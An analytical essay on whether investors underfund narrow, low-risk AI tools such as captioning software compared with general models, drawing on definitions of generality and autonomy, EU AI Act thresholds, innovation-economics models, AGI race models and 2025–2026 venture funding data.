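# Do Markets Underfund Narrow, Low-Risk AI Tools Compared with General Systems?

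## What counts as a narrow tool, a general system and underfunding

Artificial intelligence products differ in how many jobs they can do. A captioning program only turns speech into on-screen text. A general model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can also transcribe speech, as well as translate and summarise text and write computer code. A few companies that build general models raise most of the new capital going into AI, while developers of captioning software and similar products raise far less.

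Any funding gap between narrow tools and general systems may be a sensible response to demand, since few buyers want to pay for a captioning tool if a model they already use captions just as well. It may also be a market failure, in which useful products get too little funding because their developers cannot collect enough of the value they create. The questions are which explanation fits the evidence, whether the answer matters for safety, and what incentives could correct a market failure if there is one.

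A narrow tool is an AI system that its makers build and deploy for one bounded task. A general system is an AI model, or a product built on one, that can do many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) makes a similar distinction, saying that narrow AI needs retraining before it can take on a new task, whereas general-purpose AI can do things that nobody trained it to do. Aguirre adds that narrow AI, like ordinary software, has a predictable range of behaviour even when its results are surprising. For example, a chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it will still only play chess.

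An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself. However, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, and the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on the outcome ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's focuses on a language model that directs its own process and use of software tools. Some definitions also require breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents as acting across multiple domains, but it also profiles AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, as a specialised agent. It seems better to leave breadth out of the definition, because narrow agents such as self-driving cars exist.

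### Three scales: generality, autonomy and capability

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Autonomy is how far it can act without human direction or oversight. Capability is how well it does the tasks within its range. The three vary separately, though people often talk as if they rose together.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 for autonomy because it can do the whole job of driving in certain circumstances, but a 2 for generality because all its skills belong to one family of tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot without added tools, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. The car is therefore more autonomous than the chatbot but less general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and excludes them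 from its scope for that reason, even though they can drive independently.

The usual reference for capability is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), often cited as "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks). It ranks both narrow and general systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, has the highest rank, as "superhuman narrow AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework grades autonomy separately, as a feature of how people and the system interact.

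Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the "emerging" level, but that rating is now out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reports that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, but still fail at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

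Neither framework rates a captioner, but its place is easy to find: one task, and no action beyond producing text from whatever audio arrives.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning program | One task | Low: converts the audio it receives | Good on clear speech, weaker on noisy audio |
| Self-driving car | One family of tasks | High: drives without a person in the areas it serves | High at driving, none elsewhere |
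| Protein-structure predictor | One family of tasks | Low: a researcher supplies the input and uses the result | Beyond any human |
| Chatbot | Many unrelated tasks | Partial, and higher once it has tools | Expert at many tasks, poor at some simple ones |

A system's place on these scales can also change after release. Connecting a model to a web browser or a payment system, for example, can turn it into an agent without broadening its knowledge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chat model that could operate a computer, one grade higher than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy but the same for generality. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that score high on all three scales. This view is the basis of one version of Tool AI, the proposal to build AI that informs or assists people on bounded tasks instead of autonomous general agents.

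None of the three scales measures risk directly. A low-risk system is unlikely to cause severe harm through error, misuse or loss of control, and a narrow tool may not be low-risk. Tenant-screening software does only one job, but an error can leave a family without a home. Conversely, a small general model that runs offline on a phone can draft, translate and summarise, but is probably too weak to cause severe harm.

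### How regulators draw the line

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal consequences of this distinction to how developers build the two kinds of system. A task-specific system starts from examples of the task labelled with the right answers. Evaluators can hold back some of those examples, run the system on them and count the errors, so the test has a clear target, a known scope and a reproducible result.

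A general model learns by predicting missing pieces of its training data, and no single task defines success. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts or rank job applicants, and each use carries different dangers. Regulators who target the model itself must rely on technical properties such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm. They would rather regulate uses. Their examples of task-specific systems are those for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening, which all raise worries about fairness and accountability, so these examples don't support equating "narrow" with "safe".

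The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission must review the list every year. Under guidelines from July 2025, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

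A model that passes the computing threshold can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech. A captioning model therefore counts as narrow in EU law however much computing power its developer uses. The presumption of "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties for general-purpose models, begins at 10^25 operations, a hundred times above that threshold. A modest general model can therefore avoid the presumption, while a hiring tool is listed as high-risk.

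### Where the categories blur

Experts disagree even about standard examples. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as narrow, as does Aguirre. Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because users can adapt models of this type to other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. Morris and colleagues also class the image generator DALL-E 2 as narrow, while Bengio and colleagues list DALL-E 3 as general-purpose. The versions differ, but most of the disagreement comes from how each group counts tasks.

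There is no neutral way to count a system's tasks or purposes. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that if generality means diversity of purposes, a basic encryption algorithm is more general than a language model, because encryption is used in nearly every kind of software. A language model also looks narrow if it is described by the operation it performs, predicting the next fragment of text. A captioning tool has one task or dozens, depending on whether each language counts separately.

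A bigger difficulty in tracking funding is that many narrow products are now thin layers over a general model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says that general-purpose models "form the basis for a range of downstream AI systems", and Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that designs a customer-service chatbot and runs it on another company's system. Wang and colleagues hold that a general model stays general even after a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a single prediction task. Whether a captioning app of this type counts as a narrow tool or a general system therefore depends on whether one classifies the product or the model underneath. Part of what the app's customers pay goes to the model's developer, and part of the investment in that developer supports captioning.

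Laboratories that build general systems also build narrow tools. Google DeepMind produced AlphaFold and also develops the Gemini models, so the company's total spending doesn't show how much goes to each. The most workable rule is probably to classify a product by the job its makers sell it for, and to record separately whether it runs on a general model.

### What underfunding means

Narrow tools are underfunded if one more dollar spent on them would yield more social value than the same dollar spent on general systems, where the market now puts it. Social value includes benefits and harms to everyone, including people who never bought the product. If N(x) is the social value of spending x dollars on narrow tools and G(y) is that of spending y dollars on general systems, this condition is N′(x) > G′(y), where the prime mark denotes the value that the next dollar adds.

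That condition does not depend on whether x is smaller than y. Suppose investors have put $100 million into captioning and $100 billion into general models. If the next million dollars would bring the public $500,000 worth of captioning improvements or $2 million worth of general-model improvements, captioning is not underfunded, even though general models have received a thousand times as much money. If those two values were reversed, captioning would be underfunded at the same levels of investment. Costs also differ for technical reasons. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a captioner may need less.

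If general systems expose outsiders to serious danger, the social value of the next dollar spent on them falls. Narrow tools could then be underfunded by comparison, even if the market rewards captioning adequately. This comparison is only relative, so both could deserve more money than they get, or both could deserve less.

Economists have standard terms for the ways a market can misdirect money. The cost of developing a captioning model is a fixed cost, meaning it stays the same however many people use the product. Developers recover it through the markup, the difference between the product's price and the cost of supplying one more unit, but customers with little money may not be able to pay much of a markup. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. For example, a patient whose hospital goes offline in an AI-assisted cyberattack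 bears an external cost. Crowding out occurs when funding for one activity reduces funding for another. For example, laboratories building general systems might bid up engineers' pay until a captioning firm could no longer hire.

Remedies come in two main forms. A push incentive, such as a grant or a tax credit, lowers the cost of development. A pull incentive rewards only a finished product, through a prize, a guaranteed purchase or a period of exclusive sales rights. Governments have used both for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare for developers to expect a normal commercial return.

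### Three claims to test

The case for shifting money towards narrow tools combines three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that capital is concentrated in a few companies that build general systems. Investment records can settle this, though the answer depends partly on how companies are classified. For example, if a captioning app is a thin layer over a general model, a database that classifies the app as narrow and its model supplier as general will give a different split from one that classifies both by the underlying model.

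Underfunding can also mean that narrow tools get less money than their social value warrants. Investment totals cannot establish this, for the reasons above. Better evidence would be that people gain much more from a tool than its developer can charge, or that nobody builds worthwhile tools without a subsidy. Performance comparisons also matter, because if general systems already do a job as well and as cheaply, another dollar spent on the specialised version adds little value. Healthy revenues and steady private investment in a field such as captioning would be evidence against underfunding in that field, though not necessarily in fields with poorer customers.

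The last claim is that better funding for narrow tools would make AI safer. Accident and misuse records for both kinds of system are relevant, but a good record for narrow tools would not be enough to establish it. It also matters whether the new money would displace spending on general systems or add to the total, and whether the tools would protect people, as software that finds security flaws might. This claim could be false even if the claim about social value is true. For example, captions could be worth far more to deaf viewers than the market pays for them, and a subsidy could correct that without changing the general models that the largest laboratories train.

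## What economic theory predicts about where the money goes

Economists have no standard model of investment in narrow and general AI, but several models of innovation fit parts of the problem. Some imply that too much money goes to general systems, while another implies that too little goes to both general systems and the tools that rely on them. Much of the disagreement is about what share of a technology's social value its makers can collect, and whether they also pay for the harm it does.

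### A tool that is worth building but does not pay

Suppose a firm is considering a captioning tool for a minority language. The tool would cost F dollars to build and would have n users, each of whom would gain v dollars from it over its lifetime. The firm can collect a share s of that gain, and serving one more user costs it nothing. It will build the tool if s·v·n exceeds F, but the tool is worth building for the public if v·n exceeds F. A tool that costs more than s·v·n but less than v·n is therefore worthwhile but unprofitable.

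Let F be $2 million, n 50,000 users, v $60 and s 0.3. The users would gain $3 million in total, so the tool is worth more than it costs. But the firm would collect only $18 from each user, or $900,000 in total, and lose $1.1 million. To break even, it would have to collect $40 of each user's $60.

The share s is low for three common reasons. A firm that charges everyone the same price must set one that people with little money can afford, so it gives up the extra that others would have paid. Imitators push the price down further. Some of the benefit goes to people who never buy the tool, such as colleagues who can now hold a meeting with a deaf employee.

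Now suppose the firm adapts an existing general model instead of training its own, and F falls to $500,000. The same $900,000 of revenue now leaves a profit of $400,000, so the firm no longer needs a subsidy to build the tool. Investment in general systems can therefore relieve a shortage of narrow tools.

Reuse doesn't always have this effect. If the supplier of the general model charges the firm $10 per user, the firm keeps $8 per user, or $400,000 in total, and the tool is unprofitable again. The general model may also produce captions itself. Since v measures what users gain over their next-best option, a general model that captions nearly as well as the tool might reduce v from $60 to $8. The total benefit would then be $400,000, less than even the reduced cost, so investors would be right not to fund the tool.

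A small market is not a market failure in itself. The number of users appears in both the private and the public condition, so with 20,000 users the total benefit would be $1.2 million, less than the $2 million cost of the original tool. The two conditions differ because of s, the share of the value that the developer collects. Developers of general systems also collect only part of the value they create, so a low s for narrow tools is not enough to determine where the next dollar should go. That requires a model that includes both technologies.

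### Two technologies competing for the same researchers

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) models an economy where a fixed number of researchers choose between improving two technologies that do similar jobs. His examples are clean and dirty energy, prevention and cure in medicine, and tools that assist workers and machines that replace them. For AI, the two technologies could be narrow tools and general systems.

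The economy's output Y combines two products, Y₁ and Y₂:

Y = [γ₁Y₁^((ε−1)/ε) + γ₂Y₂^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ give each product's importance. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch from one product to the other when prices change. If ε is large, a small price difference leads many buyers to switch. If it is close to zero, buyers need the two products in nearly fixed proportions.

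Each product in turn has its own production function, Yⱼ = Xⱼ^α · Rⱼ^(1−α), where R is a resource such as fuel and X combines workers with machines. When every kind of machine sells at the same price, X takes the form

Xⱼ = Tⱼ · xⱼ^(1−β) · Lⱼ^β

Here L is the number of specialised workers, x is the quantity of each kind of machine, and T (Acemoglu's N) is the number of kinds invented so far. T measures how advanced the technology is, and the same workers produce more when T is higher.

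New ideas raise T. For technology 1 they arrive at the rate

η₁ · T₁^((1+δ)/2) · T₂^((1−δ)/2) · S₁

where S₁ is the number of researchers working on it and η₁ is their basic productivity. The important term is δ, the degree of path dependence, which lies between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, past advances in either technology help equally with the next advance in technology 1. As δ approaches 1, only technology 1's own past helps, so whichever technology is ahead becomes easier to improve.

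Each new idea earns its inventor a profit π, which depends on the markup and on how much the market buys. Researchers go where their ideas earn most, and they work on both technologies only if the rewards are equal. Multiplying each technology's rate of ideas per researcher by its profit, and cancelling what the two sides share, gives the condition that sets relative effort:

η₁ · T₁^δ · π₁ = η₂ · T₂^δ · π₂

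An advance in one technology makes its product more plentiful and cheaper, which lowers the profit from further advances and sends researchers back to the other. Path dependence has the opposite effect because it makes research on the leading technology more productive. Which effect is stronger depends on δ multiplied by σ, an elasticity that rises with ε. If δσ is below 1, the price effect is stronger and research continues on both technologies. If it is above 1, all research ends up in one of them.

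Heavy concentration in general systems could arise in this way without misallocation. When δσ exceeds 1, a planner maximizing social welfare would also put every researcher into a single technology. The market may still pick the wrong technology, but concentration alone does not show that it has.

### Where the market and the planner part

Acemoglu compares the market's choice with that of a planner who can assign researchers but cannot change prices. Two differences separate them. The planner counts harm to outsiders, which inventors ignore. The planner also counts the whole contribution of an idea to output, whereas inventors count only their profit. If τ is a technology's unpriced harm as a share of the value it adds, and μ is its markup as a fraction of cost, the planner's ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the market's ratio, is

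[(μ₁/(1+μ₁)) ÷ (μ₂/(1+μ₂)) × (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁)]^(σ/(1−δσ))

A result of 1 means the market has the balance right, and a result below 1 means it has too much of technology 2. The fraction μ/(1+μ) is the share of each sales dollar left after the cost of supplying the product, so it plays much the same role as s in the captioning example. When sellers of technology 2 keep more of each sales dollar than sellers of technology 1, or when technology 2 does more unpriced harm, too many researchers work on it. The exponent magnifies these differences, and it grows as buyers switch more readily and as path dependence gets stronger.

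Market size doesn't appear in this formula because a bigger market for one technology changes where researchers go and where the planner would send them by the same proportion. In this model, too, neglecting a small market is not a mistake unless markups or harms differ.

There is good evidence that inventors respond to profits. Drug research follows market size, and car makers patented more clean technology and less dirty technology when taxes raised fuel prices. There is less evidence on markups. Acemoglu knew of only one relevant study, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), which found that the fixed length of patents favours late-stage cancer treatments over early treatment and prevention.

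To estimate δ and σ, he reworked data from three earlier projects. For automation, he used patents from 66 countries whose workforces are ageing at different speeds. For health care, he used medical articles on 279 diseases in 193 countries, and for energy, he used car-industry patents from 3,412 firms. He then added separate figures for markups and harm.

| Field | Technology the market overdoes | Measured distortion | Planner's ratio ÷ market's ratio | Welfare loss |
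|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines that replace workers | Harm to displaced workers, τ = 0.07 | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% of consumption |
| Health care, by markups | Cures | Markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
| Health care, by health gained per dollar | Cures | Shortfall in healthy years, τ = 0.37 | 0.58–0.59 | 17–18% of health-care consumption |
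| Energy, US climate damage only | Fossil-fuel technology | τ = 0.13 | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% of consumption |

With worldwide climate damage included, τ for fossil fuels rises to 0.94 and the planner would all but end research on them.

The automation row shows the exponent's effect. The harm is only 7 percent of the value added, yet the planner would want about a fifth less automation relative to other technology. The welfare loss is still small, and it falls to 0.2 percent if only half of workers lose income in the way the main estimate assumes. A large error in the direction of research can therefore cause a fairly small welfare loss.

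Acemoglu asks readers to treat all these figures with "ample caution", and the health-care markups need the most. His model caps the markup at β/(1−β), which is about 122 percent for the β he uses in health care, but the estimate for cures is 170 percent. Lowering it to 122 percent would still leave the planner's ratio at only about half of the market's, so the direction of the market's error seems more certain than its size. He had no usable markups for automation and energy, so he assumed they were equal.

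### The missing numbers for AI

Nobody has produced the equivalent figures for narrow and general AI. The formula requires the markup on each, the unpriced harm from each, how easily buyers switch between them, and the strength of path dependence. The markups can't be calculated from price lists, because developers' costs are mostly private and many sellers of narrow products pay a general model's developer for each use. The harm from general systems is even harder to estimate, since the largest part of it may come from a catastrophe that has not happened.

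These gaps change the answer considerably. Suppose general systems do unpriced harm worth a tenth of the value they add, narrow tools do none, and markups are equal. With the δ and σ that Acemoglu found for health care, the planner would choose a ratio of general to narrow technology 12 percent lower than the market's. The figure is 25 percent with his automation values and about 45 percent with his energy values.

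The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Makers of a specialist product with few rivals may keep more of each sales dollar than makers of general models who compete on price. In that case, the markup term biases the market towards narrow tools, and only a large enough difference in harm would reverse that bias.

Acemoglu bases his view of AI on other grounds. He argues that researchers prize systems that match human performance, and that the influence of dominant companies and of research approaches from the 1950s and 1960s has pushed the field too far towards automation. He presents this as a possible distortion and does not measure it. Whether a system automates work is also a separate question from whether it is narrow or general, since a warehouse robot with one job can replace workers and a general chatbot can help them do their jobs better.

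### Why markets explore too few alternatives

In the cases discussed so far, both technologies have had buyers. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considers a technology that has no buyers yet, using the example of the electric car. Until the first decade of this century, almost all transport research went into petrol vehicles, although people widely expected demand for alternatives to grow as oil prices rose.

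His simplest version has two periods and one researcher, who divides time between a technology that sells now and an alternative that may replace it later. An improvement to the current technology pays at once. An improvement to the alternative pays only if the switch happens, with probability p, and only if nobody has overtaken the invention by then. If others overtake it with probability u, the researcher spends a share x of the time on the current technology such that

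h′(x) · [1 + (1−p)(1−u)] = h′(1−x) · p(1−u)

where h gives the chance of success for a given amount of time, and the prime mark denotes the extra chance from a little more time. The left side is the reward for more work on the current technology, and the right side is the reward for more work on the alternative. As u approaches 1, the right side shrinks to nothing and the researcher abandons the alternative.

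A planner would not abandon the alternative, because an overtaken invention still has value as the base for the next one. This example assumes an even chance of a switch in demand, improvements of 20 percent, and a chance of success equal to the square root of the share of time spent. If others overtake half of all inventions, the researcher gives the alternative about 4 percent of the time, while the planner would give it 11 percent. If others overtake nine in ten, the researcher gives it 0.2 percent and the planner 12 percent. The researcher's share falls because the private gain from preparing for a change in demand shrinks as the field moves faster.

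The argument applies to AI designs that would find buyers only if laws or tastes changed. These include specialist systems meant to replace general models in jobs where customters might one day demand tighter limits on what the software can do. General models were also in this position before chatbots had paying customers. The argument covers fewer narrow tools than it might seem to, because some, such as captioning software, already sell.

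Those years suggest that markets do not always neglect the alternative. Acemoglu's explanation is that researchers differ in their skills, tastes and beliefs, so some will work on an unpopular approach because they enjoy it or expect it to succeed. In his model, this variety reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, used a simpler model and also found that the market produces too little work on the alternative. But he doubted that crowded fields discourage newcomers, as they do in the original model because each invention is soon overtaken. He suspected that crowds attract people, since researchers learn from one another, and that electric cars lagged because too few good engineers were working on batteries. He called this speculative, but if he is right, an underfunded narrow field might stay small for lack of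 a critical mass of researchers, even when its products could be profitable.

### Why general systems may be underfunded too

In the models above, researchers who work on one technology are unavailable for the other. General systems are also an input to narrow tools, as in the captioning example, and this leads to a different prediction.

*General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) studies technologies that many industries build on, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. An advance in the general technology makes it more rewarding to develop applications, and new applications make it more rewarding to improve the general technology. Developers on each side therefore create benefits for the other side that they can't fully charge for.

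Suppose a better speech model would cost $100 million to develop and would add $20 million of value in each of ten industries. The total gain would be $200 million, but if the developer could collect only 40 percent of it, its revenue would be $80 million and it would not build the model. Suppose also that a captioning firm could spend $3 million improving its own product and create $5 million of value. If half of that value went to viewers and to the model's developer, which would sell more usage, the captioning firm would collect only $2.5 million and would not invest either. Each decision makes the other investment less attractive, because the developer sees little demand from applications and the captioning firm has only the old model to work with.

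When the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation from both, and say progress may slow further if each side has trouble predicting what the other will develop. Companies that sell products built on a general model face this uncertainty, since the model's next version may improve their product or make it unnecessary.

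Closer ties between the two sides reduce the problem. A laboratory that develops both a general model and the applications counts the benefits to both when it decides what to fund. This gives large AI companies a reason to build narrow tools in-house, and the theory therefore applies more strongly to independent toolmakers than to Google DeepMind.

This theory contradicts the view that general systems get too much money, but it doesn't settle whether narrow tools are underfunded relative to them. If more investment in either would be worthwhile, the next dollar should go to the kind whose developers capture a smaller share of the value they create. The theory also doesn't account for danger. A steam engine could explode and kill people nearby, but its makers had no reason to fear a catastrophe that would affect everyone, including themselves.

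### A race that firms would rather not be in

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why fear of such a catastrophe may not restrain investment. In the paper's model, firms compete to reach AGI first, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while spending more on safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe but delays its arrival.

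When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, because a cautious firm is more likely to lose to a competitor. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, even for the firm that succeeds. Firms still race in markets above that size.

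A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a firm if no catastrophe follows, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and q is the probability of catastrophe once any firm reaches AGI. The firm that reaches AGI first can expect 100(1−q) − 300q. If a rival reaches it first, the firm can expect −300q.

With few firms and plenty of spending on safety, q might be 15 percent, which makes reaching AGI worth +40. With many firms cutting back on safety, q might be 30 percent, and reaching AGI is worth −20. But a firm that lets a rival get there first can expect −90, so it still does better by winning. All the firms would be better off if none went ahead, but no firm can bring that about by dropping out alone. In a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

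When a firm decides whether to enter, the loss from catastrophe drops out of the comparison because the firm would bear it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect in a model of two rival states, and argues that it also holds with more players. The effect weakens if the firm's own entry noticeably raises the chance of disaster, because staying out would then reduce its expected loss.

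In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the critical market size, and lowers it when the number is below. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, additional resources can improve safety when there are few firms because developers can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. This complicates arguments that start from the concentration of capital in a few companies, since spreading the same money over more general-purpose developers would increase the danger in this model.

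*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives numerical results for a related model. In that model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule.

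These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also separates two motives for speed: each laboratory bears only part of the hazard it creates, and each wants to take the commercial prize from its rivals. In the main case, the contest for the prize is the larger motive. But this finding follows partly from Gan's assumption that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. The finding also weakens when the danger is lower. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk when the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and for 44 percent when it is 25 percent, averaged over the two orders in which the motives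 can be removed.

Other models of competition give less uniform results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose capabilities may exceed what is safe. The firms can sustain a strategy of racing until they reach the safety threshold, then advancing only as fast as it rises. According to Gan's summary, endless racing can persist when the risk is low but not when it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but also that some firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

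None of these race models includes narrow tools. They describe how developers of general systems behave once they have resources, but not how investors chose between those developers and a captioning firm. They are still relevant to that choice because they suggest that general systems may impose a large harm that investors don't pay for, and show that part of the private reward for speed comes from taking a prize that a rival would otherwise have won, which adds nothing to the total value created.

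### The assumptions that decide between the predictions

A single comparison brings these theories together. Investors who can move money freely will keep doing so until the last dollar earns the same return in both places. Let s_N be that return as a share of the social value the last dollar creates in narrow tools, and s_G the same share for general systems, with harm to outsiders already subtracted from social value. Then s_N·N′(x) = s_G·G′(y), where N′ and G′ are the social values of the next dollar, and so

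N′(x) ÷ G′(y) = s_G ÷ s_N

Narrow tools are therefore underfunded if investors capture a larger share of net social value from general systems (s_G) than from narrow tools. Spillovers to application makers reduce s_G. Unpriced harm and contests for a prize raise it by shrinking net social value, and either could push it above 1, in which case investors earn more than society gains.

Suppose investors capture 30 percent of the benefits of narrow tools, which do no harm, and 20 percent of the benefits of general systems. If general systems also do no harm, the ratio of the general share to the narrow share is two-thirds, and the next dollar does more good in general systems. If general systems cause unpriced harm equal to half of their benefits, investors capture 40 percent of the net benefits, the ratio rises to four-thirds, and the next dollar does more good in narrow tools. Narrow tools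 are therefore underfunded relative to general systems when the harm from general systems exceeds a third of their benefits.

The comparison works less well for a tool with a large fixed cost. If a language has no captioning model, a quarter of the money needed to build one achieves nothing, so investors have to judge the project as a whole. Worthwhile tools are therefore most likely to go unbuilt in small, neglected fields, whatever the industry's average capture share.

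The ratio also doesn't show where money for narrow tools should come from. If the two kinds of system mainly compete for the same researchers, as in the 2023 model, funding one takes people away from the other. If narrow tools mainly run on general models, cutting investment in those models could raise the cost of the captioning tool from $0.5 million back towards $2 million and make it too expensive to build. Both relationships probably exist, and their relative importance varies by product. For example, a protein-structure model with its own training data depends much less on general language models than a captioning app that pays to use one.

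The result depends most on the expected harm from general systems. Spillovers and markups might shift the ratio up or down by about half, but estimates of catastrophic risk differ by far more. With the capture shares above, general systems need the next dollar more if catastrophe is almost impossible, and narrow tools need it more if the expected harm exceeds a third of the benefits. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the market for captions and still disagree about which needs the money more.

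## What the investment figures show and what they cannot show

Several organisations track investment in AI. Their figures show how concentrated the capital is and whether specialised companies lost funding as the large laboratories gained it, but they reveal little about social value.

### How concentrated the money is

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), provides one of the broadest counts. It covers private investment worldwide in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total reached $344.7 billion in 2025, 2.3 times the 2024 figure. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, received $170.9 billion of that, more than three times as much as the year before.

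The OECD counts only venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in the hope of fast growth. AI firms' share of the world's venture capital rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 61 percent in 2025, when they received $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion invested. Deals above $100 million accounted for about 73 percent of the AI money, and deals above $1 billion for roughly half.

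Funding was more lopsided in the first half of 2026. Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, reports figures from Crunchbase, a company that tracks startups. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, or 43 percent of the $510 billion that startups raised worldwide.

Funding then became less concentrated. In the third quarter AI companies took $102 billion of a smaller total of $159 billion, or 64 percent, according to the Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each and together took about a third of all funding, whereas 16 such companies had taken 53 percent in the second quarter. The largest rounds of the third quarter, at $5 billion each, went to Databricks, a data-software company, and Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory.

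The claim that capital is concentrated is well supported. The 43 percent figure is especially strong evidence because it refers to two named companies that both build general models, so it stays the same however a database classifies other companies. That classification does affect any estimate of how the remaining money divides between narrow and general systems.

### Which companies count as AI, and which as general

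The databases disagree even about the size of the venture market. For 2025, the OECD's total is $427 billion and Crunchbase's is $440 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports a total of $512 billion from the data company PitchBook. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) reports $332.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion for the second, about a tenth more than Crunchbase.

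The definition of an AI company makes a larger difference. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at just over a quarter of global venture funding in 2025, less than half the share the OECD reports for the same year. Nearly every software company now uses some AI, so strict and loose definitions can produce very different totals. Startups also have a reason to call themselves AI companies. According to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, the median US AI company this year was valued at $83 million before its Series A round (usually the first large round after seed funding), compared with $44 million for other startups.

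None of these sources separates narrow tools from general systems. The nearest division in Stanford HAI's data is between generative AI and everything else, but a generative tool can be narrow, such as a program that only composes music. A company can also serve general systems without building one. Mercor, which raised $350 million in 2025, recruits experts to help laboratories train their models. If an analyst counted it as non-generative, its funding would look like support for an alternative to general systems, even though its business depends on their growth.

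Stanford HAI also sorts investment by focus area. The largest area by far, at $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, and Stanford HAI warns against reading it as a measure of any one of these. Medical and healthcare AI received $11.8 billion, legal technology $3.8 billion and educational technology $1.4 billion. The 18 areas that describe a field of application, from drug development to drones, add up to about $94 billion, or 27 percent of the total. That is only a rough guide to spending on narrow tools, since some companies in those areas aim to build general systems. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, wants to build a general-purpose "brain" for any robot.

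PitchBook's division looks more promising. Its *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* (2025) defines "horizontal platforms" as general-purpose tools and infrastructure for many industries, and "vertical applications" as tools built for particular sectors. It puts autonomous machines and semiconductors in separate groups. According to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), horizontal platforms raised $109 billion in 2025 and vertical applications $94 billion.

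However, these categories sort products by customer rather than by how many jobs they do. An assistant for hospitals might write notes, answer patients' questions and handle billing, which makes it vertical but fairly broad. Speech-recognition software that does one job for broadcasters, courts and universities could count as horizontal. PitchBook also describes vertical applications as "built on top of horizontal platforms", so part of the $94 billion pays for the use of general models.

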